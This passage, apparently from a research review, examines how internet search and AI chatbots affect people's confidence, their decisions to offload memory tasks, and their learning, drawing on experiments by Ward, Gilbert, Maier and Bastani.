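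The searchers might have felt better informed because they had just spent time reading good explanations. To control for time and content, Fisher and his colleagues had a comparison group read the same explanations without searching for them. The searchers still rated themselves higher. They did so even when their searches turned up nothing useful, which suggests that the act of searching mattered more than what people found.

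None of these people had to explain how tornadoes form. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that without a measure of performance, the experiments couldn't show that anyone overestimated their ability. Two randomly assigned groups should know about equally much about tornadoes, so if their ratings differ, at least one group is wrong, but it could be that the group with lower ratings underestimated itself.

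### Predicting a score without Google

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then filled in a questionnaire on "cognitive self-esteem", which measures how highly people rate their own thinking, memory and ability to find information. The Google users rated themselves higher, on their own memory as well as on finding information.

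*We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* (McCombs School of Business) reports that in the second experiment, Ward told people they would take another test without outside sources and asked them to predict their scores. Those who had used Google on the first test expected to do better. In the third experiment, people made the same prediction and then took the second test. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) reports that the Google users again expected higher scores than the others but did no better.

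This is much better evidence than a rating from 1 to 7, but it doesn't show that Google raised anyone's confidence. People who use Google may keep their original opinion of themselves because, unlike people who answer ten questions alone, they don't find out how hard such questions are.

Some figures in Ward's doctoral dissertation, *One with the Cloud* (2013), suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. In an experiment with easy, moderate and hard quizzes, people who had answered alone based their predictions closely on the score they had just got (a correlation of 0.84). For Google users the correlation was only 0.11, although that figure may be low because most of them had similar, high scores. On the hard quizzes, Google users still predicted higher future scores, even though using Google had not significantly raised their cognitive self-esteem. That result is easier to explain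 by their never having struggled with the questions than by an inflated self-image.

A group that made its predictions without taking a quiz first would show how much each explanation contributes. That matters less for forecasting dependence, because under either explanation, people who always look things up expect more of their memory than equally able people who have just tested theirs.

### Why an answer might feel like one's own

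Ward attributes the effect to the speed of the search. People who see a question often have a feeling of knowing, the sense that they remember the answer even though it hasn't come to mind yet. Google supplies the answer before they have finished trying to remember it. They recognise it, and that feels like proof that they knew it all along. Asking a friend doesn't have this effect, because they have to find the friend and wait while he thinks, which makes it clear that the answer came from his memory.

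If speed is responsible, a slow search engine should remove the effect. Ward tested this in his dissertation with 118 people, some of whom used a copy of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds. He chose that delay because people in a pilot study took about 21 seconds to answer similar questions from memory. People who used normal Google predicted higher unaided scores than people who didn't use Google (*d* of about 0.7, calculated from the published statistics). People who used slow Google predicted lower scores than those who used normal Google, and did not differ significantly from those who didn't use Google.

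Ward also told the people using slow Google to keep trying to think of the answer while they waited, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of trying to remember. Outside a laboratory, people waiting for a slow page may look at something else.

Another experiment in the dissertation, with 135 people, suggests that the effort of trying to answer first is enough to keep Google from raising people's estimates of their own knowledge. Some participants had to write down their own answer to each question before checking it with Google. They predicted about the same unaided scores as people who never used Google, and lower scores than people who used Google straight away. We would also expect this result if what matters is finding out what one doesn't know.

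The last of the 2021 experiments directly tested whether people lose track of where an answer came from. People answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia users and were more likely to say they had known an answer that they had found online. Ward suggests that having to read some of an encyclopedia article to find a fact reminds people that the fact came from somewhere else.

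Other researchers have found that the ease of a search matters, though not always in the way Ward describes. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found, as Fisher had, that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages made no difference. But people who did no searching became just as confident if they first saw a list of search results with short previews. Eliseev and Marsh think that a glimpse of the text makes it seem familiar when people reach it.

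In her dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, Eliseev (2022) found that searching can also lower confidence. People felt less sure of their knowledge after looking up translations online or solving word-search puzzles, where the searching felt awkward. Flanagin and Lew (2023) manipulated how easy information was to process and found only "qualified support" for the idea that ease makes people rate themselves higher.

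These explanations don't fit well with Fisher's finding that people rated themselves higher even after fruitless searches. A search that finds nothing gives people no quick answer to mistake for a memory and no preview to make a text familiar. Searching may have a separate effect on confidence, or Fisher's finding may be less solid than the others. People can also have a misleading feeling of knowing without a computer, and Lew and Flanagin (2024) ask whether technology causes the confusion at all or only makes an older one easier to fall into.

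Just having internet access may make people more modest about what they know. In *Answers at Your Fingertips* (2015), Ferguson, McLean and Risko asked people general knowledge questions and let some of them look up any answer they didn't know. Those people were more likely than the others to say they didn't know an answer, and reported a weaker feeling of knowing. They made this judgement before they searched, whereas Ward's participants judged themselves afterwards, so both results can be right if people become overconfident only after searching.

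### Counting the internet as part of what one can do

People who rate themselves highly after a search may not be making a mistake. In ordinary life, someone explaining how tornadoes form can check her phone first. If she rates her ability to explain them at 5 out of 7, she may mean that she could do it fairly well with her phone. Some philosophers go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind if it is always at hand and the person trusts it. On their view, she would be wrong to leave the phone out of her rating.

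Fisher and his colleagues anticipated this objection. They showed people brain scans with different amounts of activity and asked which best matched their own brain when answering questions like those in the experiment. The searchers chose scans with more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their own heads. But a person who feels confident for any reason may choose a scan with more activity, so the scans are not a very independent check on the ratings.

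Ward's predictions are less open to the objection because he asked people how many questions they would get right with no outside sources, which rules out counting the phone. The objection still applies to parts of his questionnaire, since people who have just used Google successfully have some reason to rate themselves as good at finding information. In the experiment where some people wrote down their answers first, those people rated their own thinking and memory clearly lower than the ordinary Google users did, but they did not rate their ability to find information significantly lower. So people seem able to tell the two kinds of ability apart once they have seen what they can do alone.

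*Information without knowledge* (2022) also avoids the problem, by comparing people's confidence with what they had learned. In five experiments, people prepared for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. If they were only counting the internet as part of their ability, they should have become less confident when asked how much they had learned for a quiz.

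### Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself

Several studies that researchers cite as replications measured something else. Stephanie Pieschl (2021) had people write answers to Fisher's questions, with or without the internet, and say how confident they were that each answer was good. People were more overconfident when they used the internet (*d* = 0.55). Mattes and Pieschl then repeated the test with 166 people, who each wrote four short explanations, two with the internet and two without. Two raters who didn't know which were which scored the explanations from 0 to 7. The measure of overconfidence was

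bias = confidence that the answer is good − score the answer received

so a positive number means that a person thought too well of her answer. After writing, the average bias was 0.55 with the internet and 0.25 without. The difference corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16, less than a third of Pieschl's original effect. Mattes and Pieschl call it significant (p = 0.035), but they used a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. People's predictions before they wrote showed much the same pattern.

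Part of this overconfidence may arise because people and raters disagree about what makes a good explanation. A researcher may give a low score to an account of the heart that would satisfy a child. When Mattes and Pieschl showed participants the scoring guide before two further questions, the participants became less overconfident. But the drop was similar whether or not they had the internet, so there is little sign that the guide corrected an error specific to searching.

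According to the same paper, Dunn and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with factual questions, where people judged their performance less accurately when they had used the internet. All three studies show that people can overrate an answer they found online, but not that people think they could have given it unaided.

| What people judged | Studies | Result after searching | Compared with an unaided score? |
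|---|---|---|---|
| An answer written with the internet | Pieschl; Mattes and Pieschl; Dunn and colleagues | More overconfidence, sometimes only slightly more | No |
| Their knowledge of unrelated topics | Fisher, Goddu and Keil | Higher ratings | No |
| Their grasp of material they had just searched for | *Information without knowledge* | Equal or higher confidence, lower scores | Yes |
| Their score on a coming quiz without Google | Ward | Higher predictions, no better scores | Yes |

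The best-supported claims are that people overrate how well they have learned what they searched for and overestimate how well they will do on a similar quiz, because researchers checked both against an unaided score. The claim about unrelated topics is the most surprising and the least secure. Nobody has shown how far those ratings were from people's actual knowledge, and explanations based on speed or familiarity don't account for why a person who reads about zippers would then feel that she understands tornadoes. A weakness of Ward's result is that all eight experiments are the work of one researcher, so an independent, preregistered repeat of the one with the second quiz would be especially useful.

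### Thinking too well of work done with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), the AI study that journalists cite most often on this subject, examines work done with AI. In the first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second experiment, with 452 people, gave similar results.

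On most tests of this kind, the people who do worst overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared when people used AI, and people at all levels tended to overestimate themselves. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. Many participants seem to have pasted in each problem and accepted the first reply, so they had little basis for judging whether it was right.

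Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they had solved with ChatGPT's help. A person who says 17 when the true number is 13 has trusted ChatGPT too much or checked it too little, but she might still correctly estimate that she would have solved 10 without it. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted ChatGPT on reasoning problems were more confident in their answers, even when the chatbot had misled them. Both results are worrying for anyone who relies on AI-assisted work, but neither tests the prediction that looking things up makes people overrate their own knowledge.

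### Do chatbot users know how little they have learned?

In seven experiments with 10,462 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) had participants learn about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web search. Participants then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the chatbot wrote shorter and less original advice, and readers were less likely to say they would follow it. This held even when both groups had received the same core facts.

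The chatbot users also reported that they had learned less deeply, so their judgement of their own knowledge was in the right direction. This counts against a simple version of the prediction, that a polished answer makes people feel more knowledgeable than a list of links does. Adhikari proposes a similar idea, that fluent AI explanations will raise people's sense of understanding more than their ability to recall or use the material.

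But people can rate themselves lower and still overrate themselves more. Suppose web searchers think they know 60% of what matters about planting a garden and really know 50%, while chatbot users think they know 50% and really know 30%. The chatbot users rate themselves lower, but they overestimate their knowledge by 20 points instead of 10. To rule this out, Melumad and Yun would have needed to compare people's ratings with their scores on the same scale. Comparing chatbots with web search was also reasonable, but web search itself seems to make people overconfident, so a chatbot could look harmless beside it and still mislead people.

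A school experiment gives more direct evidence of misjudgement. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse than other students on an exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. The students misjudged their unaided performance, so the study does test the prediction. But to notice the loss, they would have had to know how well they would have done after a different kind of practice, which they could not observe. They failed to discount the help they had received. That is a smaller error than believing that ChatGPT's knowledge was their own, but it would be enough to keep a student from changing how she studies.

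The error may not be specific to AI either. Maier and colleagues note that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test. A student who follows a teacher's worked solution on the board can make the same mistake. AI may matter mainly because it makes such support available for almost any task at any hour.

Ward's account of the mechanism has mixed implications for chatbots. Some chatbots now spend longer on a hard question than the 25 seconds Ward's slow search engine took, so users who think during the wait have time to notice that they don't know the answer. But a chatbot's reply usually lacks the surrounding article that seemed to help the Wikipedia users remember where they had found something. A user who has written a long prompt and corrected two drafts has also contributed to the result, so she may find it harder to tell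 which part was hers than someone who copied a date from a search page.

His simplest remedy would carry over easily, since a chatbot could ask for the user's own attempt before it answers. Maier and colleagues tried a different approach in a fractions experiment with 704 people. Between exercises, some of those practising with an AI assistant saw how much help they had requested and what this meant for their own skills. They asked for complete answers less often and did better on a test without the assistant. The messages may have corrected a mistaken view of how much they were learning, or simply reminded them to try harder. We can't tell which from the test scores.

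## When does offloading pay, and do people choose well?

Misjudging one's own abilities can lead to too much offloading or too little. Someone who underrates her memory may set reminders she doesn't need, while someone who overrates her general knowledge may guess at an answer she should have looked up. To test the prediction that users rely on AI more than is worthwhile, researchers have to work out how much reliance is worthwhile and then check whether users exceed it.

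### The costs and benefits of one choice

Offloading pays when a person gains more by using the tool than by doing without it, after subtracting the effort that each takes:

p(tool) × V − c(tool) > p(self) × V − c(self)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success, and *c* is the effort, measured in the same units as *V*. Suppose remembering to buy milk is worth 10 units to someone who would remember 70% of the time unaided and 95% of the time with a phone reminder. Keeping the milk in mind all afternoon takes 1 unit of effort, and setting the reminder takes 2. The reminder is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 and her own memory 7 − 1 = 6, so she should set the reminder. If she would remember 95% of the time unaided, her memory would be worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and she should rely on it instead.

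Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray studied how the effort of using the tool affects offloading by having people rebuild a pattern of coloured blocks. The harder it was to uncover the original pattern, the less often people looked at it and the more they memorised. Grinschgl and colleagues later found the same trade-off with their coloured squares.

Risko and Gilbert pointed out that people can't observe their chances of success directly, so they have to choose based on what they believe about themselves and the tool. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this idea. Participants did a memory task unaided, then again with the option of setting reminders. Those who had performed worse the first time set more reminders, but so did those who only believed that their memory was poor. In one experiment, confidence was unrelated to accuracy (a correlation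 of −0.01) but still predicted who set reminders.

In *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), Gilbert proposed that remembering takes effort because short-term memory has limited room, so each item kept there takes up space that something else could have used. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but people can set as many as they like. This would explain why, in one of his earlier experiments, people were much more likely to set reminders when they had three things to remember than when they had one.

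The inequality above covers only the task at hand. One extension, which is not part of the published account, is to add the later value of having remembered or practised, *L*, to the unaided side:

p(tool) × V − c(tool) > p(self) × V − c(self) + L

We can estimate *L* by multiplying three quantities: how many times the person will later face a similar task without the tool, how much this round of practice improves her chances of success each time, and how much each success will be worth.

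A student has a fractions problem worth 10 points. A chatbot would get it right 95% of the time and take her half a point of effort, so using it is worth 9 points. She would get it right 60% of the time herself, with 2 points of effort, so doing it herself is worth 4. But if she has an exam coming with ten similar questions, also worth 10 points each, and working through this problem would raise her chance of getting each one right by 6 percentage points, then *L* = 10 × 0.06 × 10 = 6. Doing the problem herself is then worth 10, more than using the chatbot. If she could use the chatbot on seven of the ten exam questions, *L* would fall to 1.8 and she should use it for the homework too.

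Gilbert made a similar point on BOLD's education podcast *EdTechnical* (Series 5, Episode 1), saying that people need to build basic abilities first and that "offloading is very useful after we've acquired them". Practice usually helps most when a skill is new, so *L* should be largest then.

It isn't clear how large *L* is for everyday reminders. *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) reports new research suggesting that people who rely on reminders may have less opportunity to learn to remember unaided. But Scarampi and Gilbert found that using reminders did not affect people's later unaided memory, at least in the short term.

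### How much offloading helps

People usually do much better on a task when they use an external store for it. Morrison and Richmond tested this in *Offloading items from memory*, a registered report with 114 students at two American universities. The students heard lists of two to ten letters, at about one letter per second, and then repeated each list aloud in order. For 30 lists they had only their memory, and for another 30 they could choose to write the letters down.

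| Letters in list | Students who wrote at least once | Difference when they wrote (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 69 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 6 | 101 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 105 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 108 | 1.31 |

Writing helped a lot when the list was too long to hold in mind. With four letters it made no clear difference, and with two letters students did slightly worse on the lists they wrote down than they had without paper. Morrison and Richmond suggest that writing may take a little attention away from listening, and that this shows only when writing doesn't help. Even so, a third of the students wrote down at least one two-letter list.

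In theory, students with poorer memories had the most to gain from paper, so the researchers expected them to write more often. They did not (r = −0.01), although an earlier, smaller study by Risko and Timothy Dunn had found the expected pattern. A sample of 114 has a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so a strong link is unlikely. Nobody told the students how well they were doing on the letter lists, which may be why those who needed the paper most didn't use it more.

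Burnett and Richmond's *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) found that people gain more from offloading when they have to do it than when they can choose. Offloading also reduced the differences between people's scores, especially when everyone had to do it.

The larger gain from forced offloading doesn't show that people offload too little when left to themselves, because it would appear even if everyone chose perfectly. Suppose people get 60% right from memory and 96% with notes. If those with a choice take notes half the time, they would average 78%, a gain of 18 points instead of 36. Whether they should have taken more notes depends on how much effort the notes took, which accuracy scores don't measure.

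### Finding the best amount of offloading

To tell good choices from bad ones, Gilbert and his colleagues devised the optimal reminders task, which they published in 2020. It works like this:

1. Six numbered circles appear in a box. The participant drags them to the bottom edge in order, and a new circle replaces each one.
2. Some of the new circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds before they fade to yellow. When the participant reaches one of these, she has to drag it to the edge of the matching colour.
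3. She can memorise where it goes. Or she can set a reminder by moving it next to the correct edge as soon as it appears, much as people leave a parcel by the front door.
4. Before each round, she chooses between using her memory, for 10 points per correct coloured circle, and using reminders, for a smaller number of points that varies between rounds.
5. In some rounds she has to use one method or the other, which lets the researchers measure her accuracy with each.

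These accuracy scores determine the number of points at which she should switch to reminders:

best switch point = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

If a participant gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders, her best switch point is 6, because she does better with reminders whenever they earn more than 6 points per circle. If she switches at 4, she relies on reminders too much. When offered 5 points per circle, for example, she uses reminders and earns 5, although her memory would have earned her an average of 6. Her bias is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If she switched at 8, her bias would be −2, and she would be using reminders too little.

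*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* describes the ideal as using offloading tools "as often as necessary but as seldom as possible". Most groups of young and middle-aged adults use too many reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 82 people per group in the first and 104 in the second.

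| Group | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy people predicted | Best switch point | Actual switch point | Bias | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no feedback | 65% | 47% | 6.66 | 5.06 | 1.60 | 2.30 |
| Experiment 1, feedback | 70% | 59% | 7.11 | 6.30 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 64% | 58% | 6.56 | 5.76 | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Experiment 2, predictions only | 69% | 56% | 6.94 | 6.24 | 0.71 | 2.29 |
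| Experiment 2, predictions and scores | 68% | 58% | 6.93 | 6.55 | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Experiment 2, predictions, scores and verdict | 67% | 55% | 6.76 | 5.63 | 1.13 | 1.99 |

A bias of 1.60 is statistically clear (*d* = 0.70) but reduces earnings only slightly. A person with the average scores of the first group would choose reminders when they were worth 6 points, and earn about 5.8 per circle instead of 6.5. Over the whole task, she would lose about 1% of the points she could have earned, though people further from the average lose more.

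Some people also set too few reminders, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment's no-feedback group, the average bias was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.83. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten people had a negative bias, meaning they set too few reminders. Some of that spread must be noise, since each person's switch point comes from only 16 choices, but it seems unlikely that noise explains all of it.

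### Underconfidence and effort

People in all of these groups expected to remember less than they did, which could explain why they set too many reminders. In the first group in the table, people predicted they would get 47% right without reminders. Someone who really did score 47%, and who got 97% right with reminders, should switch at about 4.9. The group switched at 5.06, so on average people chose about right for the memory they believed they had.

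But their confidence rose during the task, and by the end they expected to get 59% right. That belief implies a switch point of about 6.0, which would account for only about 40% of the bias. They presumably made most of their choices with confidence somewhere in between.

Gilbert and his colleagues had already found in 2020 that underconfidence can't fully explain why people set too many reminders. They gave some people easy practice rounds and others hard ones, and described the same level of performance either as "excellent work" or as leaving "room for improvement". Easy practice and praise made people more confident, and they set fewer reminders, though their memory was no better. The group that had both ended up overconfident. If beliefs about memory were all that mattered, this group would have set too few reminders, but they still set too many.

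Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) tested whether people also set reminders to avoid the effort of remembering. They reasoned that someone who only misjudges her memory will pick the same option whether or not the points are worth money, since she already thinks it earns the most. Someone who wants to avoid effort should rely on her memory more often when she is paid. Payment reduced the bias toward reminders but didn't remove it. People may also do the arithmetic more carefully when they are paid, so the test isn't perfect. Still, Gilbert and colleagues' review treats effort avoidance as a second cause alongside underconfidence, which seems reasonable.

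People who set extra reminders to save effort are not necessarily choosing badly. The inequality includes effort, but the task's scoring ignores it. Someone who switches at 4 when the points favour 6 may be willing to give up 2 points per circle to avoid the effort of remembering. Part of what researchers call a bias could therefore be a preference, and they can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

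*The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, by Nicole Engeler and Gilbert, lists other possible reasons. People may prefer a steady result to a higher but less predictable one, or want to avoid looking stupid. They may also be unable to calculate which option is better, but that should lead to mistakes in both directions.

### Does feedback improve people's choices?

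Engeler and Gilbert tested whether correcting people's misjudgments of their own memory would reduce unnecessary reminders. People predicted their score before each of nine practice rounds and then learned whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. Their predictions became more accurate, but they set just as many unnecessary reminders as people without the training.

Ngai and Gilbert tried again with five practice rounds and a £1 bonus for everyone who scored in the top half. In their first experiment, feedback cut the bias from 1.60 points to 0.81. The second experiment split the training into parts. One group only made predictions, another also saw their actual scores, and a third saw their scores and was also told in bold type whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves. This time the training did not reduce the bias as planned, and the group with the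 full training had a larger bias than the group with none.

Ngai and Gilbert then measured how far people were from their best switch point in either direction. The average distance was 2.42 points without training and 1.99 with the full training. They call this "strong evidence" that training helps, which is too strong because they hadn't preregistered the measure and the difference was significant only with a one-tailed test. Feedback could plausibly make some people set more reminders and others fewer, which would leave the average bias unchanged, but a new experiment should test that directly.

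Some people need encouragement to offload more. Gilbert and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which adults aged 65 to 84 remembered less than younger adults and were overconfident in their memory. When they could set reminders, they set only slightly more than the younger group and still did worse. In another experiment, using the optimal reminders task, older adults showed no significant bias toward setting too many or too few reminders, while younger adults set too many. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* reports that people with more compulsive traits set fewer reminders, and that overconfidence only partly explains why.

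Setting too few reminders can do more harm than setting too many. An unnecessary reminder to take a pill wastes a few seconds, but someone who needs a reminder and doesn't set one may miss a dose. In the 2020 experiments, people forgot about 45% of the items when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

### When the store is wrong

A circle stays where the participant puts it, but files and AI summaries can change or contain mistakes. Risko and colleagues showed in 2019 that people who rely on a saved word list rarely notice when an experimenter adds a word to it, and Pereira and colleagues later showed the same.

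Offloading can be the worse choice even when it yields more correct answers, because an unnoticed error can do more harm than a blank. Suppose a correct fact scores 10 points, a blank scores 0, and an unnoticed error loses 30. Someone who remembers 70% of the facts, and knows when she has forgotten the rest, scores an average of 7 points per fact. An external store that is right 95% of the time scores 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, so it is the better choice before counting effort. If the store is right only 90% of the time, it scores 9 − 3 = 6, and she should rely on her memory. To choose well, she also has to know how reliable the store is, and she will overestimate its reliability if she never notices its errors.

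### Choosing when to ask ChatGPT

Gilbert, Allegra Benett and Katie O'Brien adapted the reminders task to test how well people choose when to use ChatGPT. They presented the study at the University of Geneva's *2nd Cognitive Offloading Meeting* (2024). For each question, 150 people chose whether to answer it themselves for the maximum number of points or get help from ChatGPT for fewer points. The questions came from a science quiz, an entertainment quiz and two tests of creativity.

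In both quizzes and one of the creativity tests, people tended to answer for themselves when they would have scored more by asking ChatGPT. The more they overrated their own ability, the less they asked. People who used ChatGPT too little or too much on one task also tended to do so on the others. This study is the most direct test of whether people use AI too much, and its result contradicts the prediction. It deserves less weight than a full paper, though, because the conference summary gives no effect sizes.

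This result fits the reminders experiments. People in those experiments underrated their memory for coloured circles and set too many reminders. In the quizzes, they overrated their knowledge and used ChatGPT too little. In both cases, they turned to the tool when they doubted themselves. If that pattern holds, whether people use AI too much or too little will depend on the task and the person.

People who use ChatGPT outside the laboratory lose no points for asking it something, but they can still be worse off if its answer is wrong, if asking takes longer than doing the task themselves, or if they needed the practice. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people overestimated how much AI saved them, which suggests that people may often use it when it isn't worth the trouble.

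In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) looked at what happens when an AI's advice is incomplete. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event. Participants could ask an AI system for advice. For each event, it showed everyone who asked the same ChatGPT text, from which the researchers had removed a key step. People asked for advice more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in AI. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check it thoroughly and missed key information.

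People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been worse planners to begin with. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. More confidence in the AI should make people more likely to ask again, and more confidence in themselves should make them less likely to, but the experiment didn't test which effect is stronger.

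*Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) found that people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when they offloaded decisions to AI. If this finding holds, using AI may make it harder for people to judge when they need its help.

People therefore make both kinds of mistake. They may fail to ask an AI system that knows more than they do, and when they do ask, they may accept an answer they should have checked. The evidence doesn't show that people generally use AI too much, but it gives more reason to worry about how little they check its answers.

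### Asking for help or asking for the answer

Offloading is harder to judge during practice, because the harm from asking for an answer comes later. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, adults in the UK worked through ten exercises and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI, while the other four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only on request.

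Two of the groups with the assistant saw the messages about their requests after each exercise. The messages also suggested something for people to notice about their understanding in the next exercises, but did not tell them how much help to ask for. In two groups, one of which also saw the messages, people earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. They earned 10 points with guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

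| Group | People | Exercises where people asked for the complete answer | Practice score | Score on test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and messages | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and reduced points | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, messages and reduced points | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

People in the AI-only group could have earned full points by asking the assistant for every answer, but they asked for a complete answer on fewer than one exercise in five, and more than 60% never asked for one. Judged by the practice score alone, they used the assistant too little. Adding *L* to the inequality implies that people have reason to do more of the work themselves when the test also counts.

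The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). They also raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant on the one-tailed tests that Maier and colleagues had preregistered, but would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-tailed tests.

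The differences in the raw scores were small. Across the combined groups that saw the messages, people asked for complete answers on about one of the nine exercises counted, compared with one and a half for those who had the assistant without messages. On the six-question test, they scored about a third of a question higher than those without messages, which only brought them level with the people who had practised without AI.

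People who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. A rise of 10 percentage points in such requests went with 32% lower odds of answering a test question correctly. But weaker students probably ask for more answers, so this doesn't show how much harm the requests did. People who were less confident about doing fractions without AI also asked for more answers, while trust in AI made no clear difference. The confidence result matches the reminders experiments, where people also offloaded more when they had less confidence in themselves.

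People who had just asked for a complete answer asked for the next one too 70% of the time if they didn't see the messages, and 56% of the time if they did. Scarampi and Gilbert found similar persistence with reminders: people who had to use reminders in one phase, or do without them, tended to keep the same strategy when they could choose.

Reducing the points, by contrast, led people to use the assistant on fewer exercises, but they didn't ask for significantly fewer complete answers or do better on the test. Perhaps the penalty put them off the assistant altogether, although they could have asked for guidance without losing any points.

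It isn't clear why the messages worked, if they did. Before the test, everyone predicted how many questions they would get right, and the people who had seen the messages predicted no more accurately than the rest. Ngai and Gilbert's training was meant to help people choose better by improving their judgement of themselves. Maier and colleagues' messages seem to have changed what people asked for without improving that judgement, which favours the simpler explanation that the messages reminded people to try harder.

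## What do people learn when AI supplies the answer?

In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who asked for complete answers did worse on the later test, but they may already have been weaker at fractions. To test the prediction that people learn less from tasks that AI does for them, researchers have to decide at random who gets the AI and then test everyone without it.

The older experiments on storage are a limited guide here, because people had already seen the information being stored. The students who typed trivia in 2011 had read every statement, whether they expected the computer to save it or erase it. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve an equation may never work through the steps, because the AI does the retrieving and reasoning she would have learned from. The best support for the prediction therefore comes from research on what people gain by producing an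 answer themselves.

### Why producing an answer helps

In 1978, the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf asked some people to read pairs of related words and others to complete the second word of each pair from its first letter. People remembered the words better when they had completed them. Psychologists call this the generation effect. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 86 studies, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues estimated its average size at *d* = 0.40.

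Retrieving something from memory has a similar benefit, but it can take time to show. In 2006, Roddy Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they could remember. The students who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81%, against 75%) but less after a week (42%, against 56%). An experiment that tests people minutes after they used AI could therefore underestimate what they lost by not doing the work.

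People who guess wrongly and then see the right answer often remember it better than people who spend the same time studying it. In *Answer First or Google First?* (2021), Saskia Giebl and colleagues tested this idea with people who were learning to program. Those who tried to solve a problem before googling it remembered the material better than those who googled straight away. Looking something up can therefore be compatible with learning if the person tries to answer first.

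A good argument against the prediction is that beginners can learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with the same problems, as John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed with algebra in 1985. A chatbot's solution could help in the same way if the person studies it instead of copying the answer and moving on.

### Mathematics pupils in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

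Each class of pupils practised in one of three ways. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports scores as shares of the available marks. Pupils without AI earned 28% in practice. GPT Base raised this by 14 percentage points, or 48%, and GPT Tutor raised it by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised without AI earned 32%, and those who had used GPT Base earned about 5 points less, a loss of 17%. The 95% interval for that loss is about 1 to 10 points, so the evidence of harm is fairly good, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

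GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but they did about as well on the exam as pupils without AI. The estimated difference was less than half a point, and a loss of more than 3 points is unlikely. The pupils still thought they had done better than they would have without GPT Tutor. The GPT Tutor group also worked on laptops, so the laptops can't explain the loss in the GPT Base group.

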